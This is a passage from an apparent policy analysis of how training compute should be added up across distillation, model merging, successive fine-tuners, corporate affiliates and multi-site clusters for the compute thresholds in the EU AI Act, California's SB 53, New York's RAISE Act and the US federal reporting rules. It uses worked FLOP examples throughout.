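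According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting the compute used to train teacher models. The final version expressly excludes it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, 10^24 to generate private training material with that teacher, and 6 × 10^24 to train the student. Under the final guidelines, the student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while Casper and colleagues would count 9.7 × 10^25, nearly ten times the EU threshold.

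If the teacher model is on the EU market, its provider already has duties for it, so the student's low compute total does less harm. The case is harder if the company only uses the teacher internally. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. That might include a teacher used only to produce a commercial student, but the Commission has not settled this.

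New York's June 2025 bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. At two dollars per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier, a student trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $9.7 million, so the clause would have covered it. This is a neat solution because the authority doesn't need the teacher's exact compute, only confirmation that it was a frontier model.

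### Merged models

Developers can also combine the parameters of several trained models. The European Commission includes the compute that trained all of them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each copy further with 1.5 × 10^24 and averages their parameters. Each copy has a history of 7.5 × 10^24, so adding the three histories gives 2.25 × 10^25. This counts the base three times, although the developer trained it once. Erben and colleagues count a shared base once and then add the extra training of each copy:

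6 × 10^24 + 3 × 1.5 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The guidelines do not address the shared base, but counting it once is the only reading that reflects the computation performed.

Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its subnetworks for each token, from existing models. They would normally count only the largest of these models, because combining models rarely adds their capabilities together. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each could then be combined into one that stays below the EU threshold, whereas the total under the Commission's rule would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that their method could hide compute and would reconsider it if developers exploited it. An authority concerned about threshold splitting has good reason to prefer the Commission's rule from the start.

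Some products combine separate models with a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, counts models together only if the developer trained them at least partly together. Erben and colleagues also count such models separately, because routing changes no parameters and seldom creates abilities that none of the models had. The Commission's rule on merging does not apply to them either, because their parameters remain separate.

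### Abandoned runs

Suppose the developer in the main example also used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a run that went badly, then deleted the result. The European Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, so the total remains 1.05 × 10^25. Counting the abandoned run would raise the total to 1.35 × 10^25 but would not change the model's legal status.

The run could matter in a slightly different case. If the synthetic data were public, the guidelines would give 8.5 × 10^24, and adding the abandoned run would raise the total to 1.15 × 10^25. The methods compare as follows when the data is private and reusable:

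| What goes into the sum | Total, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, as Erben and colleagues propose | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Those two and private synthetic data, as in the Commission's guidelines | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All of these and the abandoned run, as Casper and colleagues propose | 1.35 × 10^25 | Yes |

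Casper and colleagues object to excluding discarded branches because developers could label much of their work as discarded. Suppose the pre-training in the example used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) and another 4 × 10^24 after it. If the developer called the first part an abandoned run, the counted total would fall from 1.05 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^24.

The guidelines do not permit this, because the final model contains parameters derived from the checkpoint. The test is whether anything from the run survives in the model. If the developer kept records of which checkpoint each run started from, those records would show whether it does.

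It is harder to decide what to count when training becomes unstable and the developer returns to a checkpoint from the day before. The updates from the lost day were discarded, which suggests that its compute should not count. But that day was part of the successful run, and an estimate based on chip-hours would normally include it. The guidelines do not specify which treatment is right. A developer who loses 2% of a run this way would do best to include it, since excluding so little compute is not worth the effort.

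### Small parts and rough estimates

Erben and colleagues propose a de minimis limit for activities that are awkward to track. A developer could leave them out if together they made up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asked for them. Unlike the 3 MW limit in the EU ETS, this limit applies to the combined total of the excluded parts, so it caps how much a developer can leave out. If a developer leaves out just under 20% and reports exactly 10^25 FLOP, the real total is just under 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

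Even this can change the result near the threshold. In the main example, synthetic data accounts for 19% of the total and reinforcement learning for 14%. The developer could not leave out both, but omitting only the synthetic data would reduce the total to 8.5 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues accept such errors because compute thresholds are meant to distinguish models that differ by a factor of ten. The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

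The European Commission sets no de minimis limit, but it accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. If the developer reported 8.1 × 10^24, the true figure of 1.05 × 10^25 would be just within that margin. But the estimate must reflect the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions, so deliberately choosing a figure at the low end would not comply.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice between two methods. One calculates compute from the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the training time, while the other uses the model's design, as in the formula with parameters and tokens. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and take a mean, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean.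 A law that adopted their method would have to specify which mean to use, because the choice can decide whether a model exceeds 10^25. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is slightly above 10^25 and the harmonic mean slightly below.

Recomputation is one cause of such differences. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token by a third, from six to eight. The Commission and the Forum leave out these repeated operations because they add nothing to the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues prefer to count every operation the chips perform, which is easier to compare with an invoice. The Commission's rule is fairer to developers with less memory, but it requires them to separate two kinds of operation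 that can't be told apart on an electricity bill.

### The case against broad counting

The strongest objection to a broad rule is that the law uses compute as an indicator of capability, and much of the compute such a rule would count does not make a model more capable. If two developers produce equally good models but one wasted half its compute on failed attempts, a broad rule might regulate only the less competent developer. Similarly, the Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include any information from them.

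Double counting is a limited objection. A rule can prevent actual errors, such as counting the same base three times in one merged model. But if a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate one set of synthetic data and trains ten models on it, each model benefits from the whole set. Counting the full amount toward each model is reasonable because the law compares each one with the threshold separately, so the ten totals don't have to add up to the developer's overall compute use.

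Distillation can cause double counting. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, then used R1 as a teacher to improve the final V3. A rule that adds all the compute behind each teacher to the student's total would count the V3 base twice, once directly and once through R1. To avoid this, the developer would need to list the training jobs behind the final model and count each one once, rather than add together the totals for each model.

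Such lists take work to compile, and a developer may not know how many operations went into answers it bought from another company's model. Casper and colleagues would allow estimates based on price and require an itemised report that explains each activity, calculation and exemption. They recognise that this adds to the regulatory burden and exposes sensitive information to more people. However, the burden would fall mainly on developers near the threshold, since a university that has used 10^23 FLOP in total does not need to investigate whether a failed experiment belongs in the sum.

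Reuse of open models is a better argument for a limit. Anyone can download such a model, its records may be incomplete, and the person who downloads it did not pay for its training. Casper and colleagues would therefore exclude free, openly available resources. They suggest an exception for resources that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. This exception would stop the developer in the main example from removing 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing its synthetic data just before training.

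The two proposals also disagree about safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities meant only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against judging a technique by its purpose, because safety training often also improves capabilities. The Commission counts training that changes a model's parameters but not tests that only diagnose its behaviour. A change in parameters is easier to check than a developer's purpose, and safety training is usually too small a share of the total for counting it to be much of a burden.

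### Direct association as a test for compute

The EU ETS sets three conditions for an attachment: direct association, a technical connection and a possible effect on emissions. An authority could apply these conditions to a model by treating the training that produces its final parameters as the listed activity and replacing the effect on emissions with an effect on capability.

The last condition would exclude very little, as in the Dresden case, because even a test of the finished model can affect which version the developer releases. The requirement of a technical connection is more useful. In training, this would be a flow of parameters, data or scores from one job into another, which leaves traces in files and logs. An abandoned run that passes nothing to another job has no such connection, even if the staff learnt a lot from it, so the test supports the Commission's exclusion of such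 runs. A reward model built to train one particular model does have a connection, since its scores steer every update. The ETS test would therefore count the reward model's training, which the Commission leaves out.

For synthetic data, the result depends on which judgment the authority follows. The reasoning that joined EPZ's coal store to its power plant would count the compute used to generate data for a model, wherever the developer produced that data. *Granarolo* sets a stricter test, which an ordinary energy supply fails. A reusable set of mathematics problems resembles an ordinary supply, while practice games that depend on the model's current state are specific to that model. This distinction is close to the second question that Erben and colleagues ask. In the main example, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP under the EPZ approach and 8.5 × 10^24 under the *Granarolo* approach. A drafter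 who borrowed only the phrase "technical connection" would therefore leave unclear whether the model exceeds the threshold.

The boundary also matters more here than in the EU ETS. A chiller can be included in an installation without adding to its rated thermal input, but every computing job counted towards a model's total adds FLOP. An authority therefore cannot draw the boundary broadly and expect irrelevant items to leave the total unchanged.

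The comparison works least well for the teacher model in distillation. The EU ETS counts the fuel a boiler burns but not the energy used to manufacture it. Similarly, the Commission's guidelines count a teacher's generation of private data but not its training. But a boiler's heat comes from the fuel it burns, whereas most of what a student model learns comes from the computation that trained its teacher. This is a good reason to count the teacher's training, at least when the same developer paid for it and kept the teacher private. The rule would also have to specify how far back to count, since the teacher may itself have been distilled from another model.

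## Adding up the training of several companies

One company may pre-train a model, another may train it further, and a third may sell it. Adding up their computation gives the model's total, but an authority also has to know which company must comply with the law, because a total above the threshold has little effect if no company is responsible for it.

### Providers and developers

Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for a model, whether it developed the model itself or had it developed. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can be a person, company or public body, inside or outside the EU, even if it gives the model away for free. The definition does not mention who owns the chips or whose engineers run the training.

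A developer cannot normally leave these duties to its customers. If it supplies a model to another business in the EU, it has placed the model on the market. If it supplies the model outside the EU and the customer then sells a product in the EU that contains the model, the developer is still the provider, unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case the customer becomes the provider.

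California's SB 53 places responsibility on frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 6 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer.

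New York has adopted almost the same definitions as California. The governor signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) repeals the June 2025 definitions, including the 100-million-dollar condition and the separate test for distilled models, and replaces them with California's list of what counts as training.

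New York's law, however, defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". If the two companies in the example worked to a common plan, New York could treat them as one person who had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The same wording appeared in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 does not define "person", so California has a weaker basis for adding the two amounts.

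### The one-third criterion

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier if it is distinct from the original provider and does not act on that provider's behalf. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute, the Commission takes this as an indication of such a change.

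The criterion is relative because the same additional data requires more computation on a larger model. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it instead uses one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

This substitute can be much stricter than the main criterion. If a developer publishes a model and reveals that training it took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, another company can add up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP without meeting the criterion, even though that is three times the systemic-risk threshold for a model trained from scratch. If the developer keeps the figure secret and the other company cannot estimate it, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

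A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce those risks, as any other provider of such a model must.

The criterion leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has added less than one third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the criterion. The first company counts only its own 9 × 10^24. The same can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24, because adding one third to that figure gives 10^25.

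If the second company adds 3.5 × 10^24 instead, it exceeds one third and becomes the provider. It must then include the compute used to train the parameters it started from, which brings the total to 1.25 × 10^25, above the threshold. Under the guidelines, inherited compute therefore counts only after a company qualifies as the provider of the new version.

The Commission deliberately chose a high limit. Its FAQ describes the limit as a way to let most companies build on existing models without excessive regulation, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently reach it. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant if it greatly increased a model's capabilities. The Commission would need evidence about the model to do so, since the compute alone would suggest that the modification was not significant.

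### Affiliates' revenue and affiliates' compute

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company counts as an affiliate even if control runs through intermediate companies. New York has adopted the same revenue test, replacing one based on a company's total spending on compute (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

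A frontier developer below the revenue limit must still publish a short report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A developer above the limit must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments and say how far it involved outside evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists raising the revenue limit from 100 million to 500 million dollars among the changes lawmakers made in response to opposition.

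The law adds affiliates' revenue only after it has established that a company is a frontier developer. It contains no corresponding instruction to add affiliates' compute. Two examples show the difference:

| | One company trains the model | Two affiliates share the training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by each company | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 |
| Revenue of the company or companies | 40 million dollars | 40 million dollars in total |
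| Revenue of the parent company | 3 billion dollars | 3 billion dollars |
| Result under SB 53, read literally | Large frontier developer | Neither is a frontier developer |

In the second case, the parent's 3 billion dollars is not counted. California could argue that the parent itself trained the model through its subsidiaries, but it would have to prove that from the facts.

A company group's total revenue indicates whether it can afford the heavier duties, so it makes sense to include affiliates in unrelated businesses, such as selling furniture. Affiliates' compute should be added together only if it went into the same model, because the total is meant to indicate what that model may be able to do.

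Control also determines whose revenue counts toward the revenue test. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that affiliates may include major investors. An investor who can appoint most of the board probably qualifies, but one who owns 10% and has no special rights probably does not, however large the investment.

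### Subsidiaries of one group

An equivalent of the EU ETS operator test for AI training would be based on who chooses the data and the model's design, who can extend or stop a run, and who can use the resulting parameters. Ownership of the chips or of the company's shares would be evidence but would not be decisive.

Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its sister company adds 2 × 10^24 before releasing it in the EU. If the parent's research director approves both runs, then under a control test the parent is the person in charge of the whole training, which totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

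The European Commission can also reach the same total if one sister company acted on the other's behalf, but its guidelines contain no presumption of this. To establish it, the Commission would have to examine budgets, instructions and access to the parameters. If the subsidiaries make their own decisions, a test based only on control treats them as separate, even though they have the same owner.

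This is a reason not to rely only on who controls the training. An AI group could move a training stage to an affiliate more cheaply than the Chinese business groups that Chen and colleagues studied could move production, because the affiliate can use the same data centre. When two affiliates have trained the same model, their common ownership should therefore at least shift the burden of proof.

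### Joint ventures

If two companies in a joint venture each supply 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model, the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward the AI Act's threshold, because the threshold applies to the model. Identifying the provider is harder. According to the European Commission, it is usually the consortium's coordinator but can be the consortium itself, depending on the facts of each case.

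A control test works well if the joint company has its own staff and management, because that company then runs the training and is the natural equivalent of an operator. The test works badly if two equal partners must agree on every important decision, because each can block a run but neither can order one alone. In that case, the partners should name a responsible company in their contract before training begins, and the law could make them jointly answerable if they don't.

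Equal control also complicates the revenue test. If each partner earns $300 million and the joint company earns nothing, counting both partners gives $600 million and counting only one gives $300 million. A partner with only a veto may argue that it does not control the joint company and so is not an affiliate. In New York, the authority could reply that the partners acted in concert and are themselves the developer, so their revenue counts.

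Casper and colleagues would avoid much of this by defining a developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership. The definition is meant to stop partners from passing an unfinished model between them, even if they publish it at each stage so that the next partner can call it a free public resource. But it covers only partners with a formal agreement, and the proposal leaves crowdsourced training to more detailed standards.

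### Contractors

Suppose a bank orders a model for release under its own name in the EU. One contractor pre-trains it with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and another adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The bank is the provider because it has had the model developed and places it on the market. It must therefore count all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even though it did none of the training itself and neither contractor exceeded the threshold.

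The operator test could give a different answer. In *Granarolo*, the operator was the company that decided how much the unit ran. If the bank only specifies how well the model should perform, and the contractors choose the data and decide when to stop training, then each contractor controls its own stage and the bank controls neither. An authority that assigned compute to whoever controlled the training would then have two stages below the threshold and no company answerable for the whole.

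The AI Act's phrase about having a model developed therefore suits contract work better than the definition of an operator does. It makes the company that commissions the model responsible for adding up the stages. The bank should require each contractor to keep and hand over records of its compute, because it cannot reliably estimate the total without them.

SB 53 is less clear, because a customer that initiates training counts as a frontier developer only if it also "used" the computing power. Someone who rents chips and runs the training on them has presumably used them, while someone who buys a finished model has a stronger argument that only the contractor did. A contractor that exceeds 10^26 operations by itself is a frontier developer. But it need not publish a transparency report when it passes the model to the customer mainly for further development, because that does not count as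 deployment.

### Published parameters

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (weights), it cannot control what an unrelated company does with them. The second company chooses its own data, pays for its own chips and decides when to stop training. A control test therefore treats the two companies' training as separate, even though the second company's training depends completely on the first's.

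Some providers let customers train a model further without giving them its parameters. The customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training on its own servers. The European Commission considers that control of the parameters may matter in deciding who modified the model. Training that the customer paid for could therefore count toward the compute total for the provider's model.

The control test identifies who is responsible for each stage of training a model with published parameters, but not how much training the model has had. Both matter if several companies modify the model in turn.

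### Three modifications in succession

Suppose the original provider trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and published its parameters. One third of that compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Three unrelated companies, A, B and C, then train the model further in turn. Each starts from the most recently published version, adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training and publishes the result.

| Company | Own addition | All additions so far | Additions as a share of the original | Compute over the model's whole history |
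|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | None | 0 | 0% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| A | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 25% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| B | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 50% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| C | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 75% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Counted separately, no company exceeds 4 × 10^24, so none meets the criterion for becoming a provider. If the law added up all modifications since the original release, B and C would both exceed the limit. A single company that added the full 9 × 10^24 would also have become a provider and would have had to assess the risks of its version.

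The guidelines do not address successive modifications by different companies. Training C's version took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the one-third criterion applies to the compute "used for the modification", which most naturally means C's own work. The original provider still has duties for the model it released, but under the criterion nobody has duties for C's version, which has had 75% more training than that model.

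It is also unclear what "original model" means for B and C. If it means the model that started the chain, their limit stays at 4 × 10^24. If it means the version each company received, B's limit rises to 5 × 10^24 and C's to 6 × 10^24. Three companies that each stopped exactly at the limit could then bring the total to:

1.2 × 10^25 × (4/3)^3 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

With a fixed limit of 4 × 10^24, the companies could reach only 2.4 × 10^25. Neither reading stops a long chain of companies, because each new one starts with an unused allowance.

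An absolute limit on each modification has the same flaw. SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. Three companies that each added 2 × 10^25 operations would all have stayed below the compute limit, although their combined total would have been twice that limit.

Counting the whole history would close the gap but could be unfair to the latest modifier. Suppose a university downloads C's version and adds 10^21 FLOP to improve the model's Norwegian. The modifications now total slightly more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the university would become the provider because of work done by three other companies, and it may not know how much compute they used. A rule could avoid this by requiring the latest modifier to have made a substantial contribution of its own, which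 would be a reasonable use for a de minimis limit.

The result would be different if A had arranged for B and C to continue its work. They would then be acting on A's behalf, and all 9 × 10^24 would count as one modification. The authority should therefore check for contracts and payments between the companies before it accepts that they are unrelated.

### Regulating companies instead of models

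Much of this difficulty arises because the law has to decide which computation belongs to which model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI developers at the level of the company. Its sample rule would cover an entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The trigger could also be spending on compute alone.

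They argue that training compute is becoming a poorer measure of a model's risk. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini performed much better than earlier models, partly because they used more compute when answering questions, which a training threshold does not count. Developers may also use one model to discover a better design for another. If the new model needs little training, it is hard to say whether the first model's compute should count towards the new model's total.

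Some dangers also don't depend on a particular model's size. A company may fail to protect an important algorithm from theft or to detect an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose risks depend on how the whole business operates and can change overnight. A law that applied to the company could cover its security and management, and require regular disclosures about dangerous capabilities, without defining what counts as a new model.

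This would remove the advantage of splitting a run within one company. The company's total is the same whether it spends a billion dollars on one model or on twenty, and whatever it calls each training stage. The obvious response is to split the company. A developer with an annual budget of 1.5 billion dollars could put 800 million in one subsidiary and 700 million in another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with such schemes. Courts can sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owner, labour law can treat several businesses as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious, because only a few companies work at the frontier. These are good answers for subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule refers to a single "individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates.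 A legislature would do better to name affiliates in the rule than to leave the matter to the courts.

A genuine spin-off is harder to cover. The developer might sell most of the second company to outside investors while continuing to supply it with chips and license models to it. Common control would end, as it did when Granarolo sold its cogeneration unit, and neither company would spend a billion dollars. A revenue test is also weak here because a newly formed company has no revenue from the preceding year. The law could attribute part of the old company's spending or revenue to the new one for a limited period.

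New entrants raise a similar problem. A start-up that raises 2 billion dollars from investors can train a frontier model before it earns anything. SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to it unless affiliates brought its revenue above 500 million dollars. The sample rule handles this start-up better because it counts planned spending, but it would still miss a company that produced a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may prove too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, and they have no complete solution. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may eventually require further legislation.

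The companies in the modification example would certainly fall below the proposed spending threshold. At two dollars per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier, each company's 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about 4.2 million dollars. Together, the three companies would spend only about 1.3% of the threshold.

The opposite objection is that the sample rule could cover large companies that do low-risk work. A company might spend 1.1 billion dollars on dozens of general-purpose models for customer service, none near the frontier. The rule excludes narrow systems, but it would probably include these. How much this matters depends on the duties that covered companies would have. Regular disclosure would be a small burden, while inspections like those at a nuclear power station would be excessive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe both possibilities without choosing between them.

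A combined rule could reduce this problem. One version they discuss would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and would then regulate all of the company's risky activities. This resembles the EU ETS, where a plant that exceeds 20 MW must include even its smallest boilers in the permit. Once a developer had crossed the threshold, it would gain little by splitting its later models. The law would still need an aggregation rule, however, to correctly count the compute of the first model that crosses the threshold.

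Which companies are counted together also matters for a more recent proposal that the US executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organisation for AI discussed in a Lawfare article. The organisation would write and enforce rules binding on every frontier developer, under a government supervisor. A developer could avoid all of these rules by splitting into companies too small to qualify as members, so the definition of membership would need to cover affiliates and companies that train a model together.

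## Adding up clusters in different places

A rule can also apply directly to a cluster's computing capacity, regardless of which model the cluster trains. This capacity is the counterpart of a plant's rated thermal input. An authority can calculate it from the number and type of chips before training starts, but must first decide which chips form one cluster.

### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

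The best-known definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, the Secretary of Commerce was to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to give the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the Secretary chose other technical conditions, the duty applied to a cluster if:

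- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The order does not define a data centre. A single building may house the machines of many customers, and a large campus may have several buildings on one network. An authority would have had to decide whether such a campus was one data centre or several, much as European authorities have to decide what counts as a site.

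"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even without a direct link. This matters because machines in a large cluster mostly exchange data through switches rather than directly. The order does not make clear whether the speed of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or 12.5 gigabytes per second, refers to a single cable or to all of a machine's connections together.

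"Theoretical maximum" has the same function as "rated" in "rated thermal input", so a cluster that is idle for half the year still counts in full. But a chip's peak speed is less definite than a boiler's rating, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Many AI chips perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a cluster that reaches 6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits may reach 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits. The order covers "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a precision, so it is unclear which figure to compare with the threshold.

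The order also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 per second and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The hardware threshold therefore covered sites where someone could train a reportable model in about a month.

The cluster definition had a different effect in the part of the order on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The interim test in that part covered a model only if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition. A limit on total compute does not normally depend on location, but this one did because the cluster had to be in a single data centre.

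### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) changed all three conditions:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
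|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity, in operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |

Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the speed a chip reaches this way, which can be double its ordinary peak. The proposal also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. These details make it easier for two owners with the same chips to report the same capacity, though the proposal did not specify a numerical precision.

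The EU narrowed its aggregation rule in 2009 by removing a shared site as a ground for aggregation. Removing co-location from the cluster definition instead widened it to machines in different places, because co-location had been an additional requirement. How far it widened is debatable, because the proposal kept the phrase "data center networking". The owner of two distant sites could argue that a fibre cable between cities does not qualify, however fast it is.

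A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any such cluster that it planned to acquire or build within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to respond, that would be about 333 hours each, which is little for a company that can afford 100,000 AI chips.

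The companies most affected did not oppose reporting in principle. According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. In September 2025, the BIS agenda still listed the reporting proposal under "Final Rule Stage", as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for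 AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then.

So no American company has to report a cluster under either definition. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president collect information from industry. Revoking the order did not change the Act, so a government could propose a similar rule again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

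### Network speed and technical connection

The American definitions depend on how fast machines can exchange data, whereas the EU ETS rule depends on whether one activity is integrated into the technical process of another. Speed is easier to check, because an inspector can read it from the network equipment without knowing what the machines are computing.

But machines joined by a fast link may not be working together. If two companies rent machines in the same data centre to train unrelated models, all the machines form one cluster under the order as long as the links are fast enough. In *Granarolo*, by contrast, a shared energy connection was not enough to make the dairy's heating plant and its cogeneration unit one installation.

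Counting the unrelated machines together may still make sense, because a capacity threshold is meant to find places where large-scale training is possible, and computing hardware is much easier to reassign than a boiler. The owner of the data centre could use all the machines to train one model as soon as the rental contracts ended. The owner of the machines is also best placed to report the cluster, because each tenant uses only some of them.

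The network test is less convincing between sites, because companies buy fast long-distance connections for many reasons, such as backing up data or serving customers in several regions. A fast cable between two data centres means they might be used to train a model together, but it is weak evidence that they are.

### Two sites of 60,000 chips

Suppose there are two sites in different cities, each with 60,000 chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Each site has a capacity of:

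60,000 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Together the sites have 1.2 × 10^20, above the threshold of 10^20. Under the executive order, the authority would have compared each site with the threshold separately, because they are not in a single data centre. Under the 2024 proposal, whether to add them together would have depended on the network between them.

A legislator could base the decision on location, network speed, ownership or joint use. The results differ if a cable faster than 300 Gbit/s joins the sites:

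| Test for adding the sites together | One owner, one model | One owner, separate models | Two owners, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same location | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Fast network | Together | Together | Together |
| Same owner | Together | Together | Separate |
| Joint use on one model | Together | Separate | Together |

A location test gives the same result regardless of what the sites are used for. An ownership test resembles Korea's company threshold for emissions. It would count a cloud company's data centres on several continents together, even if each was used only to answer customers' questions. It would not combine the hardware of two companies that pool it, unless the law treated them as one company. The 2024 proposal might have allowed this, because it defined a company to include "any other organized group of persons".

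Joint use is the only one of these tests that matches the reason for the threshold, because the sites matter together only if they contribute to the same model. However, two clusters may not share a job until the day training begins, whereas a boiler's connections exist before anyone lights it. An authority that waited for joint use would lose the early warning that makes a capacity threshold useful.

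The forward-looking notices in the 2024 proposal could avoid this problem. An authority could ask developers whether they intend to use several sites for one model, and add the sites together if they do. Common ownership and a fast network would then be reasons to ask, but would not by themselves determine whether the sites are added together.

Adding the sites together also makes only a limited difference, because a model trained at just one of them could still exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations if it trained for longer. At 40% utilisation, the two sites together would perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days, and one alone would take about 48.

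### How well training works across distant sites

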